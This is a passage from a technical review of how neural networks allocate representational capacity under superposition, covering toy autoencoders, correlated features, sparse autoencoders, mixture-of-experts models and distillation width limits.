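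The calculation by Guo and colleagues starts from equal features and adds small differences in firing probability. It correctly predicts that frequent features get more space, shorter vectors and less negative biases, but it overestimates these effects when the probabilities differ by a factor of five, which is well beyond a small difference. Their simpler two-group formula treats all represented features alike, so it does not predict the fall in loss above the critical width. Above that width, the distribution of frequencies changes the coefficient of the 1/m law, as Liu and Gore argue it does in language models.

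The distinction between kept and dropped features disappears when their frequencies differ too much. For ε up to about 1, the lengths still form two groups in narrow layers. At ε = 2, tested with an average of one active feature, lengths vary continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, so there is no natural point at which representation is complete, and the critical width no longer describes a transition.

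### Reading out active features with one threshold

A low average loss does not guarantee that the network identifies the active features correctly on any given input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved conditions under which it can. In their model, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) amounts to projecting the layer onto each feature vector and applying one threshold. The readout succeeds if its nonzero outputs correspond exactly to the active features, even if the values of those outputs are inaccurate.

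For features that fire independently, each bias cancels the average interference and subtracts half the signal. If the feature vectors have length 1, the output is then 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one, plus the remaining interference. The readout is correct as long as this interference stays below 1/2 in size for all n features. If the vectors form a tight frame, the variance of the interference is at most E/m. The chance that a given output fails is then roughly e^(−m/(8E)), provided that no single overlap is too large. To make a failure unlikely among n outputs, m must be larger than about 8E log n, so a layer of width m can handle up to the order of m/log n active features.

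This is nearly the same dependence as in the critical width, E log(n/E), and Guo and colleagues suggest that a network stops representing every feature at about the width where a single threshold stops working. The two expressions are similar only in form. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the theorem guarantees a correct readout on 99% of inputs only if the layer has at least 5,800 dimensions, more than 20 times the critical width of 265. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so narrower layers may also succeed, but its standard is much stricter. It counts one wrong output among 10,000 as a failure, while a network that minimises average squared error can make occasional mistakes.

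The guarantee is much weaker if the readout has to work for every combination of active features. For example, 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are active, an inactive feature's reading can be as high as k/7, and an active feature's can be as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold can always separate active from inactive features only if k/7 is less than 1 − (k − 1)/7, which requires k to be at most 3. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that the same readout identifies correctly, because the overlaps partly cancel.

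In general, evenly overlapping vectors of this kind can handle every combination of up to about √m/2 features when n is much larger than m. The proven guarantee for random Gaussian vectors is lower by a factor that depends on log n. At a width of 265, even the ideal arrangement can handle every combination only up to about eight active features. A typical input in the experiments of Guo and colleagues has 50, so networks of that width depend on the worst combinations being rare.

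Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features to recover every combination, while sparse optimisation needs a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Thresholding, as in the ReLU readout, also needs a quadratic width to handle every combination, but a linear width with a logarithmic factor is enough to identify the active features in random combinations. This improvement requires features to fire independently, because interference no longer averages out if features with large overlaps of the same sign tend to fire together.

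## Correlated features and other loss functions, 2025 and 2026

Real features do not fire independently. Texts that mention Christmas often mention December too, so the interference that "December" causes on "Christmas" is partly evidence that "Christmas" is present. The standard results assume that all interference is noise and that the loss is squared error. Dropping either assumption changes which features a layer allocates capacity to.

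### Correlated features in small autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues had already tried two kinds of dependence in 2022. In a correlated set, all features switch on together, though their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is on at a time. When the layer had room, training gave correlated features perpendicular vectors, even if those vectors overlapped with features outside the set. With less room, correlated features moved side by side. When room ran out, a correlated pair a and b merged into the single direction (a + b)/√2, so the layer kept only their sum. Training tended to make anticorrelated features overlap, favoring opposite directions.

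One run had three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. With very sparse inputs, the six feature vectors formed a hexagon, with the vectors in each pair next to each other. As the inputs became denser, the vectors in each pair gradually merged until the solution matched principal components.

A linear example shows how correlation affects the capacity budget. Two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8 and share one dimension. The table gives the fraction of each feature's variance that the best linear readout explains.

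| Code | Capacities | Explained, feature 1 | Explained, feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = x₁ | 1 and 0 | 100% | 64% | 1.64 |
| h = x₁ + x₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| h = x₁ − x₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |

If the features were uncorrelated, the last column would be 1 in every row, so one feature could become more recoverable only if the other became less so. With correlated features, the sum in that column depends on the code. The capacities still add up to 1, because that limit depends only on the vectors, but they no longer measure recovery. A feature with no capacity can be mostly recoverable from its partner, and two features with half a dimension each can be almost fully recoverable or almost lost.

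Correlation also changes the returns to capacity. If the network encodes and decodes with the same vectors, and both weights are positive, its lowest loss is 1 − 2ρ√(C₁C₂), where ρ is the correlation. Every division of the dimension gives the same loss when ρ = 0, but an equal split is best when ρ is positive. Sharing the dimension between features can therefore lower the loss even in a linear network.

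### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 ReLU autoencoder on features that are known exactly, as in earlier toy models, but whose correlations come from real text. They built the inputs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input represents a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and has one coordinate for each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. A coordinate is 1 if its word appears in the block and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder learns to reproduce these inputs through a narrow layer.

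If the features vary in only m directions, the network can project onto those directions and recover everything without a ReLU. For features measured from their means, the interference on feature i is then

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i

which is exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own vector leaves out. Suppose twelve features varied in two directions and shared them equally. Each would have a capacity of 1/6, and the other eleven would supply five sixths of its reading.

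Text varies in many more directions than a narrow layer has dimensions, but a few of those directions account for much of the variance. A network can therefore overlap the representations of related words so that they help reconstruct one another, and still use the ReLU and a negative bias to remove the remaining interference.

When a network filters out interference, its squared weights add up to roughly the number of represented features. For a projection they add up to m, so weight decay penalizes the projection less. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with independent features, strong weight decay simply removed the rare ones.

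Prieto and colleagues first used twelve synthetic features with correlations arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

The text networks followed a similar pattern. At m = 200, the word vectors formed clusters of verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but returned when training included weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months still formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. Language models contain similar clusters and circles, which are hard to explain if vectors only spread out to avoid interference.

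The clearest evidence that overlap helps is that the network reconstructed some words better in context than alone. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members very poorly when each was the only active word, but on real passages it explained more than half the variance of each. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles". Overlap hurts reconstruction when a word appears without the words that usually accompany it. When "Christmas" appears alone, its output is only about 0.2 instead of 1, because the negative bias that prevents false positives in passages about December also lowers the output when the word is present.

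In such groups, giving capacity to one word also benefits the others. A vector for "December" helps represent "Christmas" too, so a fixed return curve for each word cannot describe the allocation. Unrelated words still compete for the same m dimensions.

It is less clear how many words depend on this help. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues call the first group "linear superposition", but their definition requires only some nonzero overlap and a good linear readout. Since 522 is less than 800, some of these words may be easy to read because each has nearly a whole dimension to itself. For example, as the layer widened, the months became closer to perpendicular well before the rarer Roman numerals did.

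A word can sit in a sensible cluster even if the network hasn't stored what distinguishes it from related words. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still clustered by meaning, because the network had placed them along directions shared with related words. Networks can also form circles without correlated inputs. Those trained on modular addition do so because the task uses sines and cosines.

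Prieto and colleagues found the same structures in a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in its input. They do not have a full mathematical account of when support between features outweighs filtering.

### Two small forum experiments

Hobbyists have tested two other departures from the standard setup. Their experiments are small and informal, but simple arithmetic explains much of what they found.

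*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a forum post, tests whether features share dimensions more readily if they are never important at the same time. The network had 20 independent features and 10 dimensions. For each input, the loss counted errors on only the first ten features or only the last ten, chosen at random. The trained network kept roughly 16 to 18 features, much as it did with fixed importances, and features overlapped within each group as well as between groups. When one group, chosen at random for each input, was set to zero instead, the network kept all 20 features, and they overlapped only between groups.

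The first result follows from the loss, because the random choice is independent of the inputs and is not given to the network. The expected loss is therefore the same as if each feature always had its average importance. An unimportant feature still interferes with its neighbours when it fires, so sharing adds less loss only when the features fire together less often. The post suggests that a larger network could achieve this by replacing "repetition" with "repetition in a comedy", a feature that is inactive outside comedies.

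Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave different firing probabilities to five features in two dimensions. The networks represented at most four of the features and often only three, while networks whose features have equal firing probabilities can represent all five. Jain does not state that the average firing probability was the same in both cases, so the unequal probabilities may not be the only cause.

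When all features were equally important, the ones that fired most often were dropped, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found in large networks. One commenter suggested that dense features take up too much room, and another that the bias can replace a feature that is almost always on. The error caused by dropping a feature supports both explanations. If a feature fires with probability p, and its values when it fires are uniform between 0 and 1, that error is p/3 − p²/4, which rises until p = 2/3 and then falls. Dropping a feature that is always on causes no more error than dropping one that fires on a third of inputs, yet the feature that is always on interferes three times as often. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, every feature was rare enough that firing more often increased the error from dropping it.

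### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

Allocating capacity is harder when a network must compute something new from each feature than when it only has to store features, as the autoencoders do. Shi and colleagues report that, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small test case for a method that splits a network's weights into parts. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which bypasses the neurons, supplied the x_i term, so the neurons had to compute 100 ReLU functions. The trained network's neurons contributed to many functions at once, and its loss was lower than if it had given 50 functions a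 neuron each and ignored the rest. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the bypass. It carried the inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Those directions overlap slightly, so each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. To correct this, the neurons had to learn

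y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. Serving half the functions gives an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature, because an ignored function costs 1/6. With M set to zero, no network trained on sparse inputs beat that figure. With random mixing, the loss fell as M grew, until its entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03. A network that had learned with mixing returned to the obvious solution's loss as soon as training continued without it.

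The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in the span of the 50 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, much as a linear autoencoder keeps the leading principal components. Weights constructed from M alone also achieved a lower loss than the obvious solution, though not as low as the trained network's. The mixing term was therefore the main cause of the original result.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and compared squared error with averages of higher powers of the error. The 50 neurons had no biases, each input was active with probability 0.02, and the target was ReLU(x). Stefan Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.

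To measure how evenly a network's error was spread across features, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. It is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors.

| Exponent of the error | Coefficient of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | half the features served, half dropped |
| 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.028 to 0.046 | all features served about equally |

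The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds. A network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error under the fourth-power loss, with a ratio of 0.06, but nobody examined its neurons in detail.

### The code under the fourth-power loss

In the smaller network, each feature activates a fixed set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword. The input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in the codeword and about −0.02 for all others. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and any two codewords share about half a neuron on average. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them.

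Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the activity that one feature produced and placing it on another feature's codeword neurons. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one input weight inside the codeword, one outside it, and an output scale. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for the solution that serves half the features.

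The choice of codewords matters little, as long as they use all neurons equally and overlap little. The researchers built an artificial code with five neurons per feature and every neuron in the same number of codewords. After they reduced its overlaps, it did as well as the trained codewords, at 1.12 times the trained network's loss. A random code with reduced overlaps had 1.36 times the trained network's loss. Without the reduction, the figures were 1.7 times for the balanced code and 1.9 times for the random one. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but some of the variation among the trained weights remains unexplained.

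### Rising and falling returns

Neither paper calculates marginal returns, so the following account is an interpretation. For the 100 inputs in which a single feature has the value 1, the correct responses form the 100-by-100 identity matrix. The network's responses form a matrix of rank at most 50, because no ReLU follows the output weights. As with any linear readout, the total squared error on these inputs is therefore at least 100 − 50 = 50, and a network that serves half the features reaches that minimum.

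On these inputs, sharing neurons can at best match giving each feature its own, so returns to capacity are constant under squared error. Inputs with several active features can favor dedicated neurons, because on a shared neuron a negative value of one feature can cancel a positive value of another. If such errors make the first fraction of a neuron given to a feature worth less than the last, returns rise with capacity, and the best allocation gives 50 features a neuron each. The 2022 autoencoders can do better by sharing because they apply a ReLU after the readout, which removes interference on inactive outputs.

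A loss that uses a higher power of the error gives less weight to interference spread over many outputs. An error of 1 on one output and errors of 0.1 on a hundred outputs have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. Most of the loss from a feature then comes from the shortfall in its own output. If a feature with capacity C is output at C times its true value, that shortfall contributes (1 − C)⁴ to the loss, and the marginal return on capacity is 4(1 − C)³. This return falls from 4 at zero capacity to 0 at full capacity, so an equal division is best.

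The even solution increases squared error. When one feature is active and positive, the trained network returns about 0.81 of its value on average. A matrix of rank 50 with 0.81 along its diagonal must differ from the identity by a total squared error of at least 69, compared with 50 for serving half the features. The low per-feature errors that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot cover only each feature's own output while it is positive, and exclude what leaks into the other outputs. Dropping half the features is therefore a reasonable solution under squared error, and training that ends there has not necessarily failed.

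### Mixture-of-experts models

A layer can also reduce the need for features to share neurons by using different neurons for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each input. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every input, so most of the computation for a neuron reserved for a rare feature is wasted. If a model can skip idle neurons, reserving one for a rare feature wastes less computation.

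Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction with autoencoders that had 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. They compared one undivided layer with layers split into 4, 10 and 20 experts. As the number of experts increased, the number of features represented per dimension fell towards one. In both kinds of model, the features' capacities added up to roughly the total number of dimensions, so the models with experts used all their capacity but divided it among fewer features.

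Although there was less sharing in the mixture-of-experts models, the undivided layer reconstructed features better. Its loss was lower at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Both kinds of model had the same total width in this comparison, whereas the 2022 argument was about models using equal computation, in which case a mixture-of-experts model could have more neurons. In separate runs with two or three features, the sharp boundaries between dropped, shared and dedicated features mostly became gradual when there were several experts.

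Evidence from full-size models is consistent with this, although the measurement is different. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) searched 12 language models for single neurons that could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models were more accurate than those in ordinary models, and the difference was larger when the router selected a smaller fraction of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters for each token, did better than the ordinary OLMo model with 7 billion, so having more active parameters does not explain the difference.

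These tests measure how well individual neurons match concepts, not how much feature vectors overlap. The comparison also favored the experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it and chose the best result from many experts in every layer. The toy experiment remains the more direct test of the 2022 prediction.

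## What has been measured in trained language models, 2025 and 2026

Computing a feature's capacity C_i requires its vector and the vectors of all the features it overlaps with. In a toy model, these are the columns of W. A trained language model has no such matrix for its hidden layers, and nobody has a complete list of the features those layers hold, so researchers have to estimate both the features and their vectors. The marginal return is harder to estimate because it also depends on how much the loss would fall if a feature had slightly more capacity and the rest of the network adjusted.

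Mistakes in the list of features change the measured capacities but not their total. Suppose two features form an antipodal pair, with a capacity of 1/2 each. A researcher who finds only one of them will conclude that it has a whole dimension to itself. A researcher who mistakes one feature with its own dimension for two nearly identical features will give each a capacity of about 1/2. The capacities add up to 1 in each case.

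Because the vectors for tokens are known, Liu and colleagues used tokens to test whether loss falls as 1/m. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the vectors of all pairs of tokens in dozens of open language models. In one group of models, most pairs were nearly perpendicular. Guha took the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as the allowable overlap and used it to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions could fit in the layer. This overlap was below 0.1 in the first group and above 0.2 in a second group, where nearly all the models use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them.

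Guha also found that larger models tend to have smaller overlaps. Overlaps between random vectors also shrink as width grows, with two standard deviations of their cosines falling from about 0.06 at a width of 1,024 to 0.03 at 4,096. The estimate is an upper limit on the number of directions available to all features together, so it does not measure how much of the layer any one feature gets.

### Estimating features with a sparse autoencoder

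For hidden layers, most researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the recorded activity h of one layer. The toy autoencoders of 2022 squeeze many features into a narrow layer, while a sparse autoencoder does the reverse and expands h into a much larger set of units. The activity of unit j, written z_j, is a ReLU of a linear function of h. The decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of direction vectors d_j, each multiplied by z_j, plus a constant. Training minimizes

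‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. The second term penalizes activity, so only a few units respond to each token. If the layer really holds sparse sums of feature vectors, the directions d_j should approximate those vectors and the activities z_j should approximate the features' values. (Below, "unit" always refers to the autoencoder and "feature" to the network under study.)

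The largest of the three autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million units. In all three, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer. The estimated features therefore left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee correct directions, because different sets of directions can rebuild the same activity. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

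### A minimum width for distilled models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Narrow students stop improving while their loss is still well above zero. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute this floor to features that the student has no room for. By their formula, a student of width m can hold at most

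m / (p ln(1/p))

features, where p is the average firing probability. The student keeps the most important ones, and the floor is the total importance of the rest. Sarkar and Deka take the formula from compressed sensing. It applies only to sparse features: at p = 1 it gives infinity, although Sarkar and Deka list its value there as one feature per dimension.

They first tested the formula on 48 versions of the 2022 toy autoencoder with up to 40 features. Predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranks the floors well. It is unclear how well it predicts their size, because the abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, but the main text lists 93.9% as the mean absolute percentage error. An error that large would mean that the average prediction was off by nearly the whole size of the floor.

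The teacher in the main experiment was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 units on three of its layers. They counted a unit as a feature if it fired on more than one token in 100,000, and measured its importance by its mean squared activity. They found 28,665 features in layer 12, of which about 218 were active on an average token. The formula gives a limit of about 27 features per dimension, so a student needs a width of about 1,065 to hold them all.

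They trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher:

| Student width | Parameters | Features it can hold | Importance of the rest | Fitted floor | Measured floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.34 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 0.98 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.72 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.64 | 0.652 |
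| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.586 |

The importances and the measured losses (in nats per token) are on different scales, so Sarkar and Deka obtained the fitted floors by multiplying the importances by 8.97 and adding 0.623. They chose both numbers to match the five measurements. The fitted floors account for 99.3% of the variance among the students. Without the added constant, the prediction fits worse than a flat line.

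### Other causes of the floor

The constant is the weak point of this explanation. The widest student has the same architecture as its teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero. Its floor of 0.586 must therefore come from training, which lasted 30,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. Sarkar and Deka treat this baseline as the same at every width, but training may fall short by different amounts in narrower students. Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%.

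The students also differ in more than width. The narrowest has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the widest, and an eighth as many neurons in each layer. With so few parameters, it might match its teacher poorly even if it could represent every feature, because it also has to compute those features.

A plain power law in width, with no information about features, fits the measurements slightly better than the feature-based account:

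11.6 m^(−0.47) + 0.13

It has one more adjustable number, so five data points aren't enough to choose between the two. Their predictions differ outside the range of widths tested. For a student of width 2,048, the power law predicts a floor of about 0.45, while the feature-based account predicts no improvement over a width of 1,024. The existing data suggest a problem with the feature-based account, because going from 768 to 1,024 dimensions lowered the loss by 0.066, about five times as much as the dropped features can explain.

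The predicted minimum width also depends on how the autoencoder was set up. If E is the average number of active units and n is the number of units in use, the predicted minimum width is E ln(n/E). A stronger penalty λ lowers E. With 100 active units instead of 218, and the same n, the minimum width would be about 570 instead of 1,065. For layer 8, the paper reports about 7,400 active units in its account of training but 235 in its table of results. With 7,400, the minimum width would be above 10,000.

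Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes to check whether the students' layers still contained six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. Even in the student of width 128, which should lack 88% of the features, accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that each broad property depends on hundreds of units, enough of which survive. That is possible, but it means the experiment did not identify any dropped feature. As a next step, they propose probing for individual features to see whether these disappear in order of importance.

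### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoders to count features without deciding which units are important enough to include. They add up each unit's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all units, which gives shares q_j that sum to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

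F = exp(−Σ_j q_j ln q_j)

If four units have equal shares of the activity, the number of effective features, F, is 4. If one unit has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the layer's width m and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

F and the sum of the capacities C_i measure different things. Sixty equally active features in 30 antipodal pairs have capacities that add up to 30, the layer's width m, while F is 60. If the sum is near m, the layer is full, but the number of features it holds can't be read from the sum. F contains no dot products, so it can't be used to tell which features share dimensions. F can also be lower than the number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues describe it as the smallest such number. For example, two independent features with 90%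 and 10% of the activity have an F of 1.4, but a linear code needs two dimensions to keep them apart.

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated the number of effective features first from the known weights and then from sparse autoencoders trained on the layer's activity. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.94. The count based on the squared Frobenius norm, which Elhage and colleagues had used in 2022, worked on the known weights but failed on the sparse autoencoders' weights.

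In Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions, F was largest in an early layer, fell in the middle layers and rose again before the end. The paper gives two values for the peak, 5,600 and about 10,000, or about 11 and 20 times the width. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way, because its value depends on the autoencoder's size and penalty. With a weak penalty, F kept growing as they added units to the autoencoder.

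A test with small transformers supports the toy models' prediction that networks share dimensions only when features are sparse. The transformers reversed or sorted short sequences, tasks for which most features are probably active on every input. As the researchers narrowed the layer, F never rose above the layer's width, and the networks eventually failed at the tasks.

### Adversarial training

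Their main experiments are on image classifiers. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, because many small disturbances can add up through interference. If so, adversarial training should make networks represent fewer features.

Bereska and colleagues found this only for hard tasks or small networks. The number of effective features fell by as much as 60% when networks had to distinguish ten classes of images, but as much as doubled with two classes. Single-layer networks with eight neurons lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In the deeper ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many.

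This pattern would make sense if a layer's capacity is limited. Adversarial inputs make interference more harmful, so a layer with little spare capacity has to drop features, while a layer with more can add features that help it resist those inputs. Bereska and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but F alone can't confirm it because F can rise without any new feature. In the four-unit example, it rises from 2.6 to 4 if the activity becomes evenly spread. Some results also don't fit the explanation, such as networks whose count rose under mild adversarial training but fell below its starting value under stronger training. Nobody has repeated the experiment with language models.

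### How the autoencoder divides its own units

A sparse autoencoder also has a limited number of units. If it has no unit for a rare feature, either the network gave that feature no capacity or the autoencoder used its units for other features. The Claude 3 Sonnet study found clear cases where the autoencoder was the limit. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the study's largest autoencoder had units for only about 60% of them.

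*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared how often the names of elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text with whether each of the three autoencoders had a unit for them. More frequent concepts were more likely to have a unit, and larger autoencoders had units for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of units in use. By this rule, an autoencoder needs about a billion units in use to have an even chance of containing a unit for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction can still preserve the layer's information about a concept that has no dedicated unit. For example, units for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

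The extra units in a larger autoencoder sometimes split an existing concept into more specific ones instead of representing new concepts. The smallest of three autoencoders had one unit for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe this division with the same mathematics as the capacity budget of October 2022. If feature i fires with probability p_i and gets n_i of the autoencoder's N units, the total loss is

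Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N

where L_i is the loss on inputs that contain the feature. For a feature that is simply present or absent, the first unit removes most of the loss and further units do nothing. The best allocation gives one unit each to the N most frequent features, which matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Some features vary in several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. An autoencoder can cover a circle with more and more units, each responding to a shorter arc. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n_i^(−β). An extra unit is then worth βp_i n_i^(−1−β), and making this return equal for all features gives

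n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

When β is small, the loss falls slowly and common features keep absorbing units. If firing probabilities fall with rank as i^(−1−α), the number of features with at least one unit grows in proportion to N when β is above α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is below α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many units would capture only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took so many units that an autoencoder with 100 million units captured only 3 million features.

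It is unclear whether real autoencoders have this problem. In tests on artificial data, autoencoders devoted thousands of units to hollow spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would for features that fire at different strengths, the autoencoders stopped benefiting after about two units per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this second result the strongest reason to doubt that real autoencoders have the problem.

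Michaud and colleagues also looked at Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, where firing frequencies fell with rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. They read this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the power as −(1 + α), which makes α negative and rules out the problem. The firing frequencies of units may differ from those of the underlying features, however, and they leave the question open.

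Their calculation assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out superposition in the network. An autoencoder would favor frequent features even if the network treated all features equally, which means the number of units it assigns to a feature does not estimate how much capacity the network gives that feature.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) questions how much features in real transformers compete. It reports detecting tens to hundreds of thousands of features per model from the signs of individual dimensions, in layers with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions. Each feature used only a small group of dimensions, typically 15 to 106. But the same method worked on toy autoencoders whose layers were full, including one with 41 features in 20 dimensions. Detecting whether a feature is active can therefore be easy even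 when features share dimensions, and it doesn't require reading the feature's value accurately.

For most predictions of the toy models, the evidence from trained networks is indirect or missing:

| Prediction | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|
| Loss from interference falls as 1/m | Language models come close, with tokens standing in for features |
| A layer that is too narrow drops its least important features | Narrower students have higher floors, but nobody has checked which features they lack |
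| Features share dimensions only when they are sparse | Small transformers that sort or reverse sequences fit the prediction |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Image classifiers contradict it when the task is easy or the network is wide |
| Splitting a layer into experts reduces sharing | Single neurons match concepts better, but no study compares the overlap of feature vectors |
| Capacities add up to the width of the layer | None outside toy models |
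| Sharing starts at a threshold of kurtosis | None outside toy models |
| All shared features have the same marginal return | None outside toy models |

The last prediction is the core of the 2022 theory and the hardest to test. Testing it would require giving one feature slightly more capacity, letting the network adjust, measuring the change in loss, and repeating this for other features. The distillation study changes the width for all features at once, and the autoencoder studies observe networks without changing any feature's capacity.
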